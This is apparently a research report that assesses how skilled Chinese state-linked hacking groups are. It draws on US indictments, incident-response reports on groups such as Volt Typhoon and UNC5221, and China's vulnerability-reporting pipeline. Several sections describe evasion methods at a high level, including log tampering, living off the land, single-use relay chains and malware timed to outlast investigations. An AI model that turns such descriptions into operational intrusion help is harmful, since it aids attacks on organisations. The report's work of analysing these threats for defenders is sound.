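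The hackers did their best work against suppliers. From 2015 to early 2017 they had access to a European communications provider, where they looked at its source code and at the certificates that show its software is genuine. They also took customers' login details and used the provider's accounts to enter the networks of an American hardware maker and a medical research organisation. They broke into the research organisation in May 2018, more than a year after the last date prosecutors give for their access to the provider. In some supply-chain attacks they encrypted the malware so that it would unlock only on chosen victims' computers, which would have made it hard for anyone else to study. As early as 2012 or 2013, Qian was working with other hackers on a control program for Winnti, a malware family that only a small circle used at the time.

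In 2019 and 2020 the same people used public exploit code and widely available malware to break into large numbers of computers through published flaws. In March 2020 they broke into a global anti-poverty charity and an American property company through a flaw disclosed only days earlier. Within about two weeks they had encrypted computers at both and demanded ransoms.

Prosecutors note that this method let the hackers avoid malware that could identify them. An investigator who saw only one of these intrusions would probably have taken the team for an ordinary contractor. The use of known flaws is poor evidence that a team has nothing better, since a capable team may save its good tools for targets that need them.

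The chats are less flattering. Jiang advised a colleague to find victims by looking up listed companies on stock-market websites, and the colleague compared the work to playing the lottery. They wanted to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, and in December 2017 Jiang reported that mining was starting on a Singapore network of more than 7,000 machines, only about 1,000 of which had been online at once. A week earlier the colleague had complained of struggling for a couple of days to break into a Swedish retailer's login server. Jiang sent him the address and password of the company's private network in a chat message.

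Chengdu 404 was strong at building tools and at getting into organisations through their suppliers. Nothing in the charges shows that it could find its own zero-days, so it does not fully meet the definition of an elite team. Still, treating it as an ordinary contractor would badly underestimate it. Installing fixes within days would have protected an organisation from much of the 2019 and 2020 campaign, but the hackers could still have got in with a login stolen from its communications provider.

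The company may have turned to crime for profit because the state gave it too little work to live on, or officials may have tolerated the crime as a kind of payment. Jiang's chat about protection fits the second explanation better. Either way, skilled people spent part of their time on mining and ransom schemes, which draw attention to an intrusion because they slow or lock the victim's computers.

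### Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu: zero-days in private hands

Xu and Zhang allegedly used some of the most valuable exploits of recent years, but the charges contain little evidence that they were skilled themselves. iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States* (2026) describes Xu as general manager of Shanghai Powerock and Zhang as a director of Shanghai Firetech.

According to the Justice Department, officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau directed both men. On 19 February 2020 Xu confirmed to an officer that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer told him to get into the mailboxes of particular researchers who were working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents.

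Prosecutors allege that from late 2020 the two men exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, widely used email software, and installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Xu told Zhang on 30 January 2021 that he had broken into another Texas university. Microsoft disclosed the campaign and released fixes in March, so if the January date is right, the pair were using zero-days. At a law firm, they and others searched stolen mail for terms including "MSS" and "Chinese sources", which suggests the bureau wanted to know who was passing information about China to Americans.

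It is unclear from the charges whether Xu and Zhang found the flaws themselves, received exploits from the bureau, or obtained them from a researcher or another company. On 28 February 2021 an officer told Xu to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer, which is some evidence that the bureau coordinated the work. If the bureau shared lists of victims in this way, it could have shared exploits too, although prosecutors do not allege that it did. Other Chinese groups also used the Exchange flaws, so Xu and Zhang were not the only ones with the exploit.

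The campaign was conspicuous. The FBI counts more than 12,700 American organisations among the victims, and hundreds of web shells remained on American servers at the end of March. A team seeking years of quiet access to a few important networks would have had reason to use the flaws much more sparingly.

A grand jury indicted the two men in November 2023, but the court initially kept the indictment sealed. The Justice Department announced that Italian authorities had arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025 as he left a plane from China. Italy sent him to the United States the following April. He pleaded not guilty, and Cluley (2026) reported in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* that he remained in a federal detention centre in Houston. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Xu denies any part in Chinese government hacking and calls his arrest a case of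 mistaken identity. Zhang is still at large. On 7 October 2026, Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* that the State Department was offering $10 million for information on his whereabouts.

Xu's defence disputes the part of such a case that is hardest for outsiders to check. What he says about himself could be true even if every intrusion happened as prosecutors describe. At a trial, the government would have to explain how it connected him to the messages, and witnesses might reveal how Powerock got the exploits. If he pleaded guilty, the public might not learn either.

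### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government rejects all these accusations. In 2014 its foreign ministry said the charges against the Unit 61398 officers were fabricated, and it suspended a joint working group on cyber issues with the United States. The government usually says that China opposes hacking and is itself a leading victim of it.

China has also accused the United States of hacking. In 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the American National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the networks of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In April 2025 the police in Harbin issued a wanted notice for three people they described as NSA agents, over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the MSS accused the NSA of hacking China's national time service.

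Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 leave no serious doubt that the United States has hacked targets in China. But whether the NSA hacked a university in Xi'an has no bearing on the charge that Wu Shurong hacked one in California. Beijing's blanket denials are also little help in judging the American charges, because it issues them whether the evidence is strong or weak. A specific rebuttal, such as proof that a defendant was elsewhere at the time, would deserve much more attention.

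### Who gets charged

Prosecutors can charge only people they can identify, and careless hackers are easier to identify. Wu reused his alias as a password, Jiang discussed his crimes in chats that investigators later obtained, and i-Soon allegedly registered hacking domains in its chief executive's name. A hacker who avoided such mistakes might never appear in an indictment.

Investigators also know about people whom prosecutors have not charged. The APT31 indictment refers to dozens of identified officers, hackers and support staff but names only seven defendants. When the APT10 charges came out in 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the United States and its allies sometimes even knew "who is at the keyboard", according to Good Morning America's *US indicts alleged Chinese hackers for 'unrelenting effort' to steal tech*. Governments have good reasons to keep some of this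 knowledge secret, since an indictment can show hackers how they were caught and intelligence agencies may prefer to keep watching a very capable team.

FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, calls Xu's extradition a rare case of a Chinese hacker appearing in an American court. Xu had travelled to Milan on holiday with his wife. Serving officers of an elite unit probably cannot travel abroad so freely, so any future trial is more likely to involve a contractor.

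Despite these biases, some of the hackers in court papers are capable. Chengdu 404 had excellent tools, though its members were careless in their chats. In 2024 prosecutors also charged Guan Tianfeng, of the company Sichuan Silence, over a zero-day in Sophos firewalls. But court papers are most likely to miss teams that are good at staying hidden, which are the teams a hardened target has most reason to worry about.

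They are also dated and give only a partial picture of the PLA. The APT40 charges became public in 2021 but cover conduct up to 2018, and the APT31 zero-day was more than seven years old when prosecutors described it. Of the six cases in the table, only the oldest concerns the army. Prosecutors charged four more PLA members in 2020 over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax, but that break-in happened in 2017 and began with a known flaw. Both PLA cases predate the 2024 reorganisation, so they are poor evidence of what the military's hackers can do now.

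## Reading incident-response reports

Incident responders are specialists a victim calls in soon after discovering a break-in, and they often never learn who the intruder was. Their reports are therefore the best public evidence on teams that prosecutors cannot identify.

### How responders reconstruct an intrusion

An investigation usually starts from a single lead, such as a security alert, a login at a strange hour or a call from the FBI. Responders copy the disk and memory of the machine involved and look for programs that do not belong there. They then work backwards through the logs. A login record may show that the intruder reached a file server from an administrator's laptop, and the laptop's records may show a connection from the VPN appliance, the device through which staff connect from outside. Responders put each event on a timeline and search the rest of the network for the same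 files, addresses and accounts. The date of the earliest event they find becomes the intrusion's start date. Linking the intrusion to a known threat group is a separate and usually less certain judgement.

This method works poorly on edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and VPN appliances, which sit between a network and the internet. Most of them cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software that records activity on laptops and servers. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's cases at Google's incident-response business Mandiant, they have little storage, so responders may find few traces. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so responders may never learn how an intruder who arrived a year ago got in. Failing to find the way in is therefore weak evidence that the break-in was clever.

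### Zero-days and how Google counts them

Responders conclude that an intruder used a zero-day when traces of the exploit are older than the maker's fix. The intruder may not have found the flaw, so repeated use of new flaws in one kind of product is stronger evidence of an elite team than a single zero-day, especially if the team uses them so sparingly that nobody notices for a long time.

Google's threat-intelligence group publishes a yearly count of the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025. They linked at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups, compared with 5 in 2024 and 12 in 2023. No other state's hackers used as many.

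The figure of ten counts the flaws that Chinese groups used, whoever found them. An attack that chains three flaws adds three to the total, and a flaw that five groups share adds one. Exploits that a team holds in reserve are not counted. According to Computer Weekly, Google was confident about seven of the ten and rated the other three as likely Chinese. SecurityWeek reports that Google attributed only 42 of the 90 flaws to anyone, so Chinese groups account for about a quarter of the attributed flaws and perhaps some of the other 48.

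Later discoveries can raise the figure too. In October 2026 researchers linked the Chinese group Volt Typhoon to two 2025 zero-days in software from the company N-able. Google's review had come out seven months earlier, so its Chinese total was too low unless its analysts already knew about the link.

Ten zero-days a year is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a team can use one flaw against a single ministry or, as in the Exchange campaign of 2021, against thousands of organisations. Kutscher also gives Mandiant's estimate that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the fix came out. That figure is easy to misread because it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws are never exploited. The estimate is a good reason not to rely on fixes alone, but fixes still block attackers who try the same flaw later.

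### What dwell time measures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions its consultants investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets intruders return) used by suspected Chinese hackers, lasted 393 days on average.

These figures cover targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between January and December 2025. They leave out victims who hired another company or noticed nothing. The espionage median includes spies from every country, so it doesn't measure Chinese skill. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average, which a few very long intrusions can pull up, so comparing it with the median of 122 may exaggerate the difference. The count starts at the earliest surviving trace, so missing logs can make an intrusion look shorter than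 it was.

Dwell time depends on the victim as well as the intruder. In Mandiant's cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time. Outsiders told them in another 34 per cent, and in the rest the attackers announced themselves, often with a ransom demand. i-Soon apparently stayed inside Sciences Po's network for almost ten years with mostly ordinary tools, which is less impressive than a month inside a company that searches its network for intruders every day would be.

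### Malware, logs and the victim's own tools

Custom malware is good evidence of skill if it solves a difficult problem, such as running on a router with almost no spare memory and hiding from the router's own checks. Responders should also establish that the malware is custom, since some of APT31's was not, and that the team did not get it from a supplier.

Intruders can delete logs with one command, but a careless deletion leaves a gap that can alert defenders. More skilled intruders remove only the entries about themselves and change the dates on files they have touched. Many organisations copy each log entry to a separate system as it is written, and an intruder who can also hide from that system shows much more skill.

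Intruders can avoid malware altogether by using programs that administrators already have, a practice known as "living off the land". Beginners do this too, because the programs are already there. A skilled operator knows which commands an administrator would normally run, from which machine and at what time of day, while a weaker one scans the whole network and mistypes commands.

A team's response to eviction may be the most informative trace it leaves, because by then the defenders are alert and know some of its methods. APT31's second piece of malware at an American steel company is a good example of planning for eviction. A team that returns through the same flaw has mainly shown that the victim did not fix it.

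### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key

When people sign in to webmail, the service gives them a token, a digital pass that stands in for the password, and signs it with a secret key. In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was reading email with tokens it had made itself, using a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A separate flaw let tokens signed with that key open the mailboxes of companies and governments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, found that the key and the flaw together could open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's cloud email service.

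The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's security staff found the intrusion in June. They had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which monitored a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or hacked devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens.

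The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but did not, and other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft examined 46 theories of the theft, including one involving a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and nine months later it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

That gap makes it difficult to judge how skilled the hackers were. Taking a key from a careless employee's laptop would require much less skill than extracting it from a well-protected system. But somebody also understood Microsoft's sign-in system well enough to exploit a mistake that the company had missed. The group's history also suggests skill. The Board notes that the industry links Storm-0558 to the theft of secret keys from the security company RSA in 2011, and to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against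 Google and more than twenty other companies.

### UNC3886: beneath the virtual machines

Mandiant gives the prefix UNC to groups it has not yet matched to a known actor. UNC3886 attacks the hypervisor, the software that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can send commands to every virtual machine running on it, and security software inside those machines detects little of what happens in the hypervisor.

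Mandiant found the method in 2022, after a Windows virtual machine ran suspicious commands sent from its host. The intruders had disguised backdoors as software packages from VMware, which makes the hypervisor. They needed administrator rights on the host to install the backdoors, so the technique is better evidence of their skill at hiding than at breaking in.

Better evidence of their skill came after October 2023, when VMware fixed a serious flaw in vCenter, the program that manages its hypervisors. Mandiant reviewed older UNC3886 cases and found that a vCenter service had crashed in late 2021 and early 2022, shortly before the backdoors appeared. VMware's software normally keeps a copy of the memory after such a crash, but most of those copies were missing. The intruders had probably deleted them to protect the exploit, which kept working for well over a year.

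The group also attacks routers. Charrier and colleagues' list of Chinese zero-days from 2025 includes one that UNC3886 used, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it affected Juniper's MX routers. Mandiant had found backdoors on such routers in 2024, and at least one could switch off logging. The intruders already had valid passwords, and Juniper no longer supported the equipment, so the victims' neglect contributed to the intrusions.

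UNC3886's known victims are mainly defence, technology and telecommunications organisations in the United States and Asia. In July 2025 Singapore's government took the unusual step of naming the group as an attacker of the country's critical infrastructure. The published cases are not enough to establish a typical dwell time, although the crash records show that some intrusions went unexplained for about two years.

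### UNC5221 and the BRICKSTORM backdoor

UNC5221 is the group behind those 393-day intrusions. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mandiant had been responding to them since March 2025, most notably at American law firms and companies that sell software as an online service. According to TechRadar's *Under the radar*, the hackers first exploited zero-days in appliances that IT departments often leave out of their inventories and central logs. They then collected passwords and moved to the VMware systems that run an organisation's virtual machines.

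The backdoor itself is well made. Kutscher reports that it runs in the memory of network appliances and routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups. In one case, Mandiant found a copy that the hackers had installed after the victim began investigating, with a timer set to keep it silent for months. The hackers had evidently noticed the investigation and planned to wait until it was over.

The choice of victims suggests a longer plan. The software companies' source code could help the group find new flaws, and the companies' systems offer a route to their customers. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Lurked Nearly 400 Days in Networks With Stealthy BrickStorm Malware* treats the analysis of stolen code as established. Google's later wording is more cautious. Charrier and colleagues write that the stolen material potentially included source code and that it "could be used" to discover flaws.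 If Google is right, one theft could make several later ones possible.

The group stayed undetected for so long partly because the victims weren't monitoring the appliances. But that was a common failing, including at companies that sell technology. The Stack's *saas firms urged to threat hunt for brickstorm* quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as expecting many organisations that search for the group to find that it has been in their networks for some time.

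### Volt Typhoon before and after October 2026

For years the public evidence on Volt Typhoon did not match its reputation for sophistication. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). American agencies later said that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly used the victims' own tools and very little malware, which made it hard to detect. But one of the best-documented victims was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for more than 300 days until the FBI warned the company, and breaking into a small-town utility is weak evidence of exceptional skill. Zetter (2026) observes in *Silent Train* that officials and researchers had called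 the group ultra-sophisticated while offering little evidence.

Much stronger evidence came out on 28 October 2026, when Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, published *Silent Train*. It describes a relay network that Volt Typhoon was already using in November 2023, shortly before American authorities began dismantling the group's old one, the KV-botnet. Many Chinese groups share relay networks, but this one appears to have been reserved for Volt Typhoon's most sensitive work.

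The operators worked from rented servers outside the United States and reached victims through a chain of hacked devices, first abroad and then ending with one in the United States. As many as six devices could separate them from the victim. They used each chain once, then removed their tools from the devices and built another. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that a new chain took less than two minutes to build and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Most sessions targeted one to five victims.

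Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) lists zero-days in products from Versa, N-able, Cisco and VeloCloud, and possibly a fifth in a Quest product. These products all manage large numbers of other machines or network links, so by taking one over, the hackers got control of much of a network without having to move through it and risk discovery. They also erased or altered logs in several cases. Cisco separately described KeyDrift, custom malware that steals the keys protecting traffic on Cisco systems, and tracks the group that uses it as UAT-11473. The group's infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, so it may be Volt Typhoon itself or a closely related team.

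Lumen found the network because the company carries a large share of internet traffic. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how Lumen researcher Michael Horka followed scattered connections until he found a repeating pattern. Lumen then warned hundreds of organisations, and the investigations that followed uncovered the zero-days. Many victims would probably have found nothing without the warning.

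Zetter reports that the hackers often stayed for only a few hours or minutes. Such short dwell times would look unimpressive, but Horka told her that the hackers also stole passwords that could give them long-term access. Visits in March and September may therefore be part of one operation, and a responder who sees only one visit will underestimate the operation.

Lumen's researchers could not always tell whether the hackers had used a known or an unknown flaw, and Horka warned against treating the findings as a complete record of the group's activity. Nobody has shown who found the zero-days. Even so, the group repeatedly used new flaws in one class of product over about three years, which an ordinary contractor would struggle to do.

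### Salt Typhoon: large damage through known flaws

Salt Typhoon probably did more damage than any of these groups, using less impressive methods. It broke into telephone and internet companies in the United States and, according to Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*, more than 80 other countries. It gained access to records about the communications of over a million American mobile phone users and to the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Chinese intelligence could use the wiretap systems to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

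In August 2025 American agencies and partners from a dozen other countries published a joint advisory on the campaign. They found that the hackers had been very successful at exploiting published flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. One of the flaws, in Cisco equipment, had been public since 2018. A White House official had earlier said that a single administrator account at one carrier could reach more than 100,000 routers. Someone who stole that account's password could have done enormous harm without much skill.

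The hackers showed more skill in keeping their access than in gaining it. They changed router settings to stay in and used the routers' own functions to capture traffic, including passwords. Kutscher names UNC5807, which the advisory treats as partly the same activity, among the espionage groups that deliberately work on devices without EDR. Understanding how a telephone network fits together is a rare skill, even if the team that has it got in through an old flaw.

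The Washington Times (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has identified two private Chinese firms as government contractors for Salt Typhoon. The advisory says investigators saw no zero-days, but the firms may still have had some, since there was little reason to use one on a carrier that had left an old flaw unpatched.

### Grading the five cases

The table uses the same four abilities and grades as the table for the criminal charges. "Strong" under finding flaws means that a group used new flaws early or repeatedly, although a supplier may have found them.

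| Group | Finding flaws | Building tools | Staying hidden | Choosing and using data | Damage | What would have helped the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | Strong | Unclear | Moderate | Strong | High | Microsoft retiring the old key on time |
| UNC3886 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Unclear | Replacing unsupported routers, logging on hypervisors |
| UNC5221 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | High, and possibly growing | Monitoring appliances and keeping logs longer |
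| Volt Typhoon | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Mostly potential | Taking management systems off the open internet |
| Salt Typhoon | Unclear | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Very high | Installing old fixes, limiting administrator accounts |

Readers can use the last column to judge how much of each attack's success came from skill, by asking what would have happened if the victim had carried out ordinary security measures well. Salt Typhoon would have lost many of its ways in. Prompt patching would not have stopped UNC5221's zero-days, but better monitoring could have cut its access from a year to weeks. The State Department was already doing more than most Microsoft customers, and the hackers still got its email because of Microsoft's mistakes.

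Weak defences therefore contributed to all five cases, but they explain some better than others. Three of the groups (UNC3886, UNC5221 and Volt Typhoon) could probably have got into a careful organisation too, though with more effort and a higher risk of discovery. These three are elite teams if they themselves discover the flaws they exploit.

The damage from an intrusion depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. Exploiting one published flaw at a telephone company can expose millions of people, far more than a skilled intrusion into a small supplier, which may yield almost nothing. Volt Typhoon's damage is hard to assess because the worst of it would happen only if China used its access in a crisis.

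### What the reports leave out

The best intrusions may never produce a report. In August 2026, American officials announced that they had seized the hacking tools of a Chinese espionage operation that had hit several federal agencies. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, writes that the attackers had got into highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. A 2025 ranking of Chinese teams based on published cases would have missed this operation. There may be others like it, and a list of known victims isn't enough to estimate how many.

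Security companies also choose which cases to publish. A report on a new backdoor that hides for a year attracts more customers and press coverage than one about a stolen password. Mandiant, which publicised BRICKSTORM, also publishes totals for its cases, and it concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Someone who reads only the case studies will think skilled intrusions are much more common than they are, even though the most skilled ones are missing from the reports.

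Victims benefit from describing attackers as sophisticated, because customers, shareholders and regulators are more forgiving if nobody could have stopped the attack. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got a Microsoft signing key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Officials who want a larger security budget have a similar incentive. The word "sophisticated" is weak evidence unless the report supports it with a detail, such as an exploit used before a fix was available or malware that came back after a clean-up.

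Even good evidence can take years to be published. Black Lotus Labs watched Silent Train for three years before publishing, partly so it could keep warning victims while the hackers did not know they were being watched. Methods that the most capable teams adopted in 2026 may not appear in a public report until the end of the decade.

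## How a few researchers and suppliers equip many operators

An incident report can establish that intruders used a zero-day, but it seldom shows who found the flaw. That matters for judging a team's skill, because far fewer people can find flaws in well-made software than can use them. In China, the organisation that finds a flaw often seems to be different from the one that uses it.

### Benincasa's two groups

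*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), an ETH Zurich study, is the fullest public account of this split. It divides China's hackers roughly into prominent vulnerability researchers, who win hacking contests and mostly work for security companies, and contractors, who break into networks for the state. Outsiders know about the contractors mainly from the i-Soon leak, American indictments and Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that has named more than 30 alleged Chinese hackers since 2017. According to Benincasa, researchers find flaws, government agencies collect them, and contractors receive the useful ones. Some researchers may never learn what happened to their discoveries.

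Benincasa calls the researchers elite, but he found little clear evidence that they take part in state hacking themselves. They have shown that they can find flaws, but that is a poor guide to whether they could stay hidden in somebody else's network for a year.

Benincasa has less evidence for his view of the contractors. They do not enter the contests and rarely report flaws to software makers, which could mean that they are less able to find flaws in Apple, Google and Microsoft products. He calls the evidence for this "rather thin", and a contractor who found a good flaw would have an obvious reason to keep it secret. i-Soon fits his account well because it had no exploits in its catalogue, but Chengdu 404 fits less well because it was good at building tools.

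### One person in every four reports

Benincasa measured the researchers by their results in public hacking contests. At Pwn2Own, a contest in Canada, entrants break into fully updated products for cash. One Chinese team won 13 per cent of the prize money in 2014, and teams from the technology companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent won nearly 80 per cent in 2017, according to his September 2024 article in War on the Rocks, *From World Champions to State Assets*. By 2018 the Chinese government had stopped researchers from competing abroad, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu that November. Entrants there demonstrated 30 working exploits against important American software in 2021, 40 per cent more than at Pwn2Own that year.

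Nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel phone at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023. Benincasa thinks the absence of the Chinese teams explains this better than the phones having become unbreakable.

Contests happen once or twice a year, so he also counted submissions to bug bounties, the programmes through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Between 2017 and 2023, Chinese researchers submitted 27 per cent of the flaws reported to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android programme. Researchers elsewhere submitted 59 per cent, and most of the rest came from people who gave no name. (The Apple figures stop in January 2022.)

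A handful of people did much of this work. Cyber Kunlun, a company that former members of a Qihoo 360 team set up in 2020, made over 40 per cent of the Chinese submissions to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023. One of its researchers, Yuki Chen, made 62 per cent of the company's submissions, according to the longer report. Together, these shares imply that he made more than 24 per cent of all Chinese submissions to Microsoft in those three years.

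Chinese researchers sent Microsoft about 22 reports a month in that period, or roughly 790 in total. Chen's share was therefore about 190, more than one a week. Chinese researchers made 18 per cent of the reports Microsoft received worldwide, so Chen alone made more than 4 per cent.

A report credited to one person may also depend on colleagues' work or on software that the whole team uses to test programs, so job changes are better evidence of what individuals contribute. Chen had made 68 per cent of his Qihoo 360 team's submissions to Microsoft. After he left, the company's submissions dropped sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose. Some teammates went with him, so the effect was not his alone. But the same pattern appeared when Zinuo Han, who specialised in Android, left Qihoo 360 and eventually joined the phone maker OPPO. The output moved with the people, and the companies they left could not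 quickly replace them.

### Why bounty counts are only a proxy

Microsoft will probably fix any flaw reported to it, so a team that wanted to keep using a flaw would not want anyone to report it. The state's most valuable flaws are therefore likely to be missing from these counts.

The counts also leave out some important products. Benincasa chose Microsoft, Google and Apple because their products contained most of the zero-days that attackers had used in recent years. But the Chinese teams with the best evidence of skill have often attacked routers and management systems from other makers, such as Juniper, Cisco and Versa. Bounty data from Microsoft, Google and Apple does not show who finds the flaws in those products.

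Each report counts once, whether the flaw merely crashes a program or gives an attacker control of it. Many submissions are anonymous, including more than a third of those to Apple. Qihoo 360 and Tencent reported far fewer flaws from 2021 onwards, which Benincasa attributes mainly to American sanctions and to researchers changing employers. Neither cause means that the researchers found fewer flaws. Chinese contests now include Chinese cars, phones and computers, according to the Insurance Journal (2025), so a year with fewer exploits against American products may only reflect a different list of targets.

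The bounty data indicate that few people can repeatedly find flaws in the most carefully tested software, and that a large part of the Chinese output depends on them. The same may be true in every country, but China is unusual because the state has arranged to see what its bug hunters find.

### From a researcher's desk to a break-in

If a researcher at a Chinese security company finds a flaw in an American firm's VPN appliance, several institutions may handle it before a contractor uses it in an attack. The evidence for the later steps is weaker than for the earlier ones.

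Since September 2021, regulations have required companies doing business in China, including American manufacturers, to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, explains how the ministry also learns of flaws found by outside researchers. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and may not publish the flaw itself before there is a fix unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They therefore take the flaw to the maker, which must report it to the ministry within two days.

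Benincasa writes that researchers must also hand over any zero-day themselves, while Cary and Del Rosso more tentatively infer such a duty from what happened to Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021 one of its engineers, Chen Zhaojun, found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in software that millions of systems use. He reported it to the Apache foundation, which maintains the software. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing work with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told the state. Whatever the rule requires, Chinese companies now have good reason to report every flaw they find.

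Chinese researchers still report flaws to foreign companies, however. Chinese submissions to Microsoft rose from about 18 a month to 22 after the rule. The rule seems to have given the state a copy of the reports without stopping them from reaching the makers, at least in Microsoft's case. Makers of industrial control systems may have fared worse. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry while receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

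Our imaginary flaw can also reach the state through the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which the MSS runs. Private companies join voluntarily but must submit flaws to remain members. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. In return, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, contributors can receive money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. The database had 15 member companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. By adding up the minimum requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that members together employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical.

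These figures are the quotas the rules set, and no outsider has counted the flaws companies actually submit. The quotas make the supply look less concentrated than the bounty data do. But a company can meet a quota of 35 with flaws that no attacker would want, so the quotas may reflect the weaker end of the industry and the bounty data the stronger end. Benincasa lists 29 companies in the top tier, including Chen's employer.

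At the next step, somebody at the MSS decides which flaws are worth keeping. The evidence is good but indirect. Moriuchi and Ladd's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (2017) found signs that the ministry affects when flaws appear in its database. Cary and Del Rosso describe the pattern as delays in publishing serious flaws that the ministry had probably passed to its hackers. In the month the study came out, the database's monthly reports stopped, and the ministry removed its historical data from the website. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the American military's Cyber National Mission Force, goes further. It states that in September 2021 a Chinese testing centre was giving flaws to the MSS's 13th Bureau to review before publication, but does not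 explain how the agencies know this.

Somebody then has to turn the report into a working exploit, and there is very little public evidence about who does this for the MSS. It could be the original researcher, the ministry's own staff, or a contractor. Chavane found that some provinces may lack the people to use the flaws they receive, which suggests that this step is an obstacle.

It is mostly an inference that vulnerability reports reach contractors, though some of the channels are known. The industry ministry must share the reports it receives with the MPS and with China's national computer emergency team. That team runs a second database, whose partners include a Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a company that has worked for the PLA. Cary and Del Rosso established that these organisations have access, but not that any of them used a particular report in an attack. Microsoft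 said in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese zero-days, based on less than a year of data.

The most nearly complete example predates the rule. At the first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018, a researcher from Qihoo 360 demonstrated an exploit that took over an iPhone through its web browser. Apple released a fix two months later. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that, according to American officials, Chinese hackers had used the same exploit against Uyghurs before the fix. The demonstration and the attacks are fairly clear, but how the hackers got the exploit is not. Ordinary contractors may not have received such exploits automatically. Benincasa reproduces a leaked chat in which i-Soon's chief executive discusses whether it would be feasible to get flaws from the contest.

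Hackers also have limited time to use the flaws the system supplies. Cary and Del Rosso cite a Mandiant estimate that in 2018 and 2019 makers took an average of about nine days to fix a reported flaw. If the maker of the VPN appliance hears about the flaw on the same day as the ministry, the hackers may have little more than a week to use it as a zero-day. After that, it works only against customers who have not installed the fix. The official channel is therefore most dangerous when makers are slow to fix a flaw or never hear about it, and when customers delay installing the fix.

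### Private sharing among friends and firms

Much of the sharing probably bypasses the ministries. According to a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, researchers and contractors often know each other from the hacker groups of the 1990s and 2000s, whose members went on to found security companies and build security teams at firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. i-Soon's chief executive came from one of those groups.

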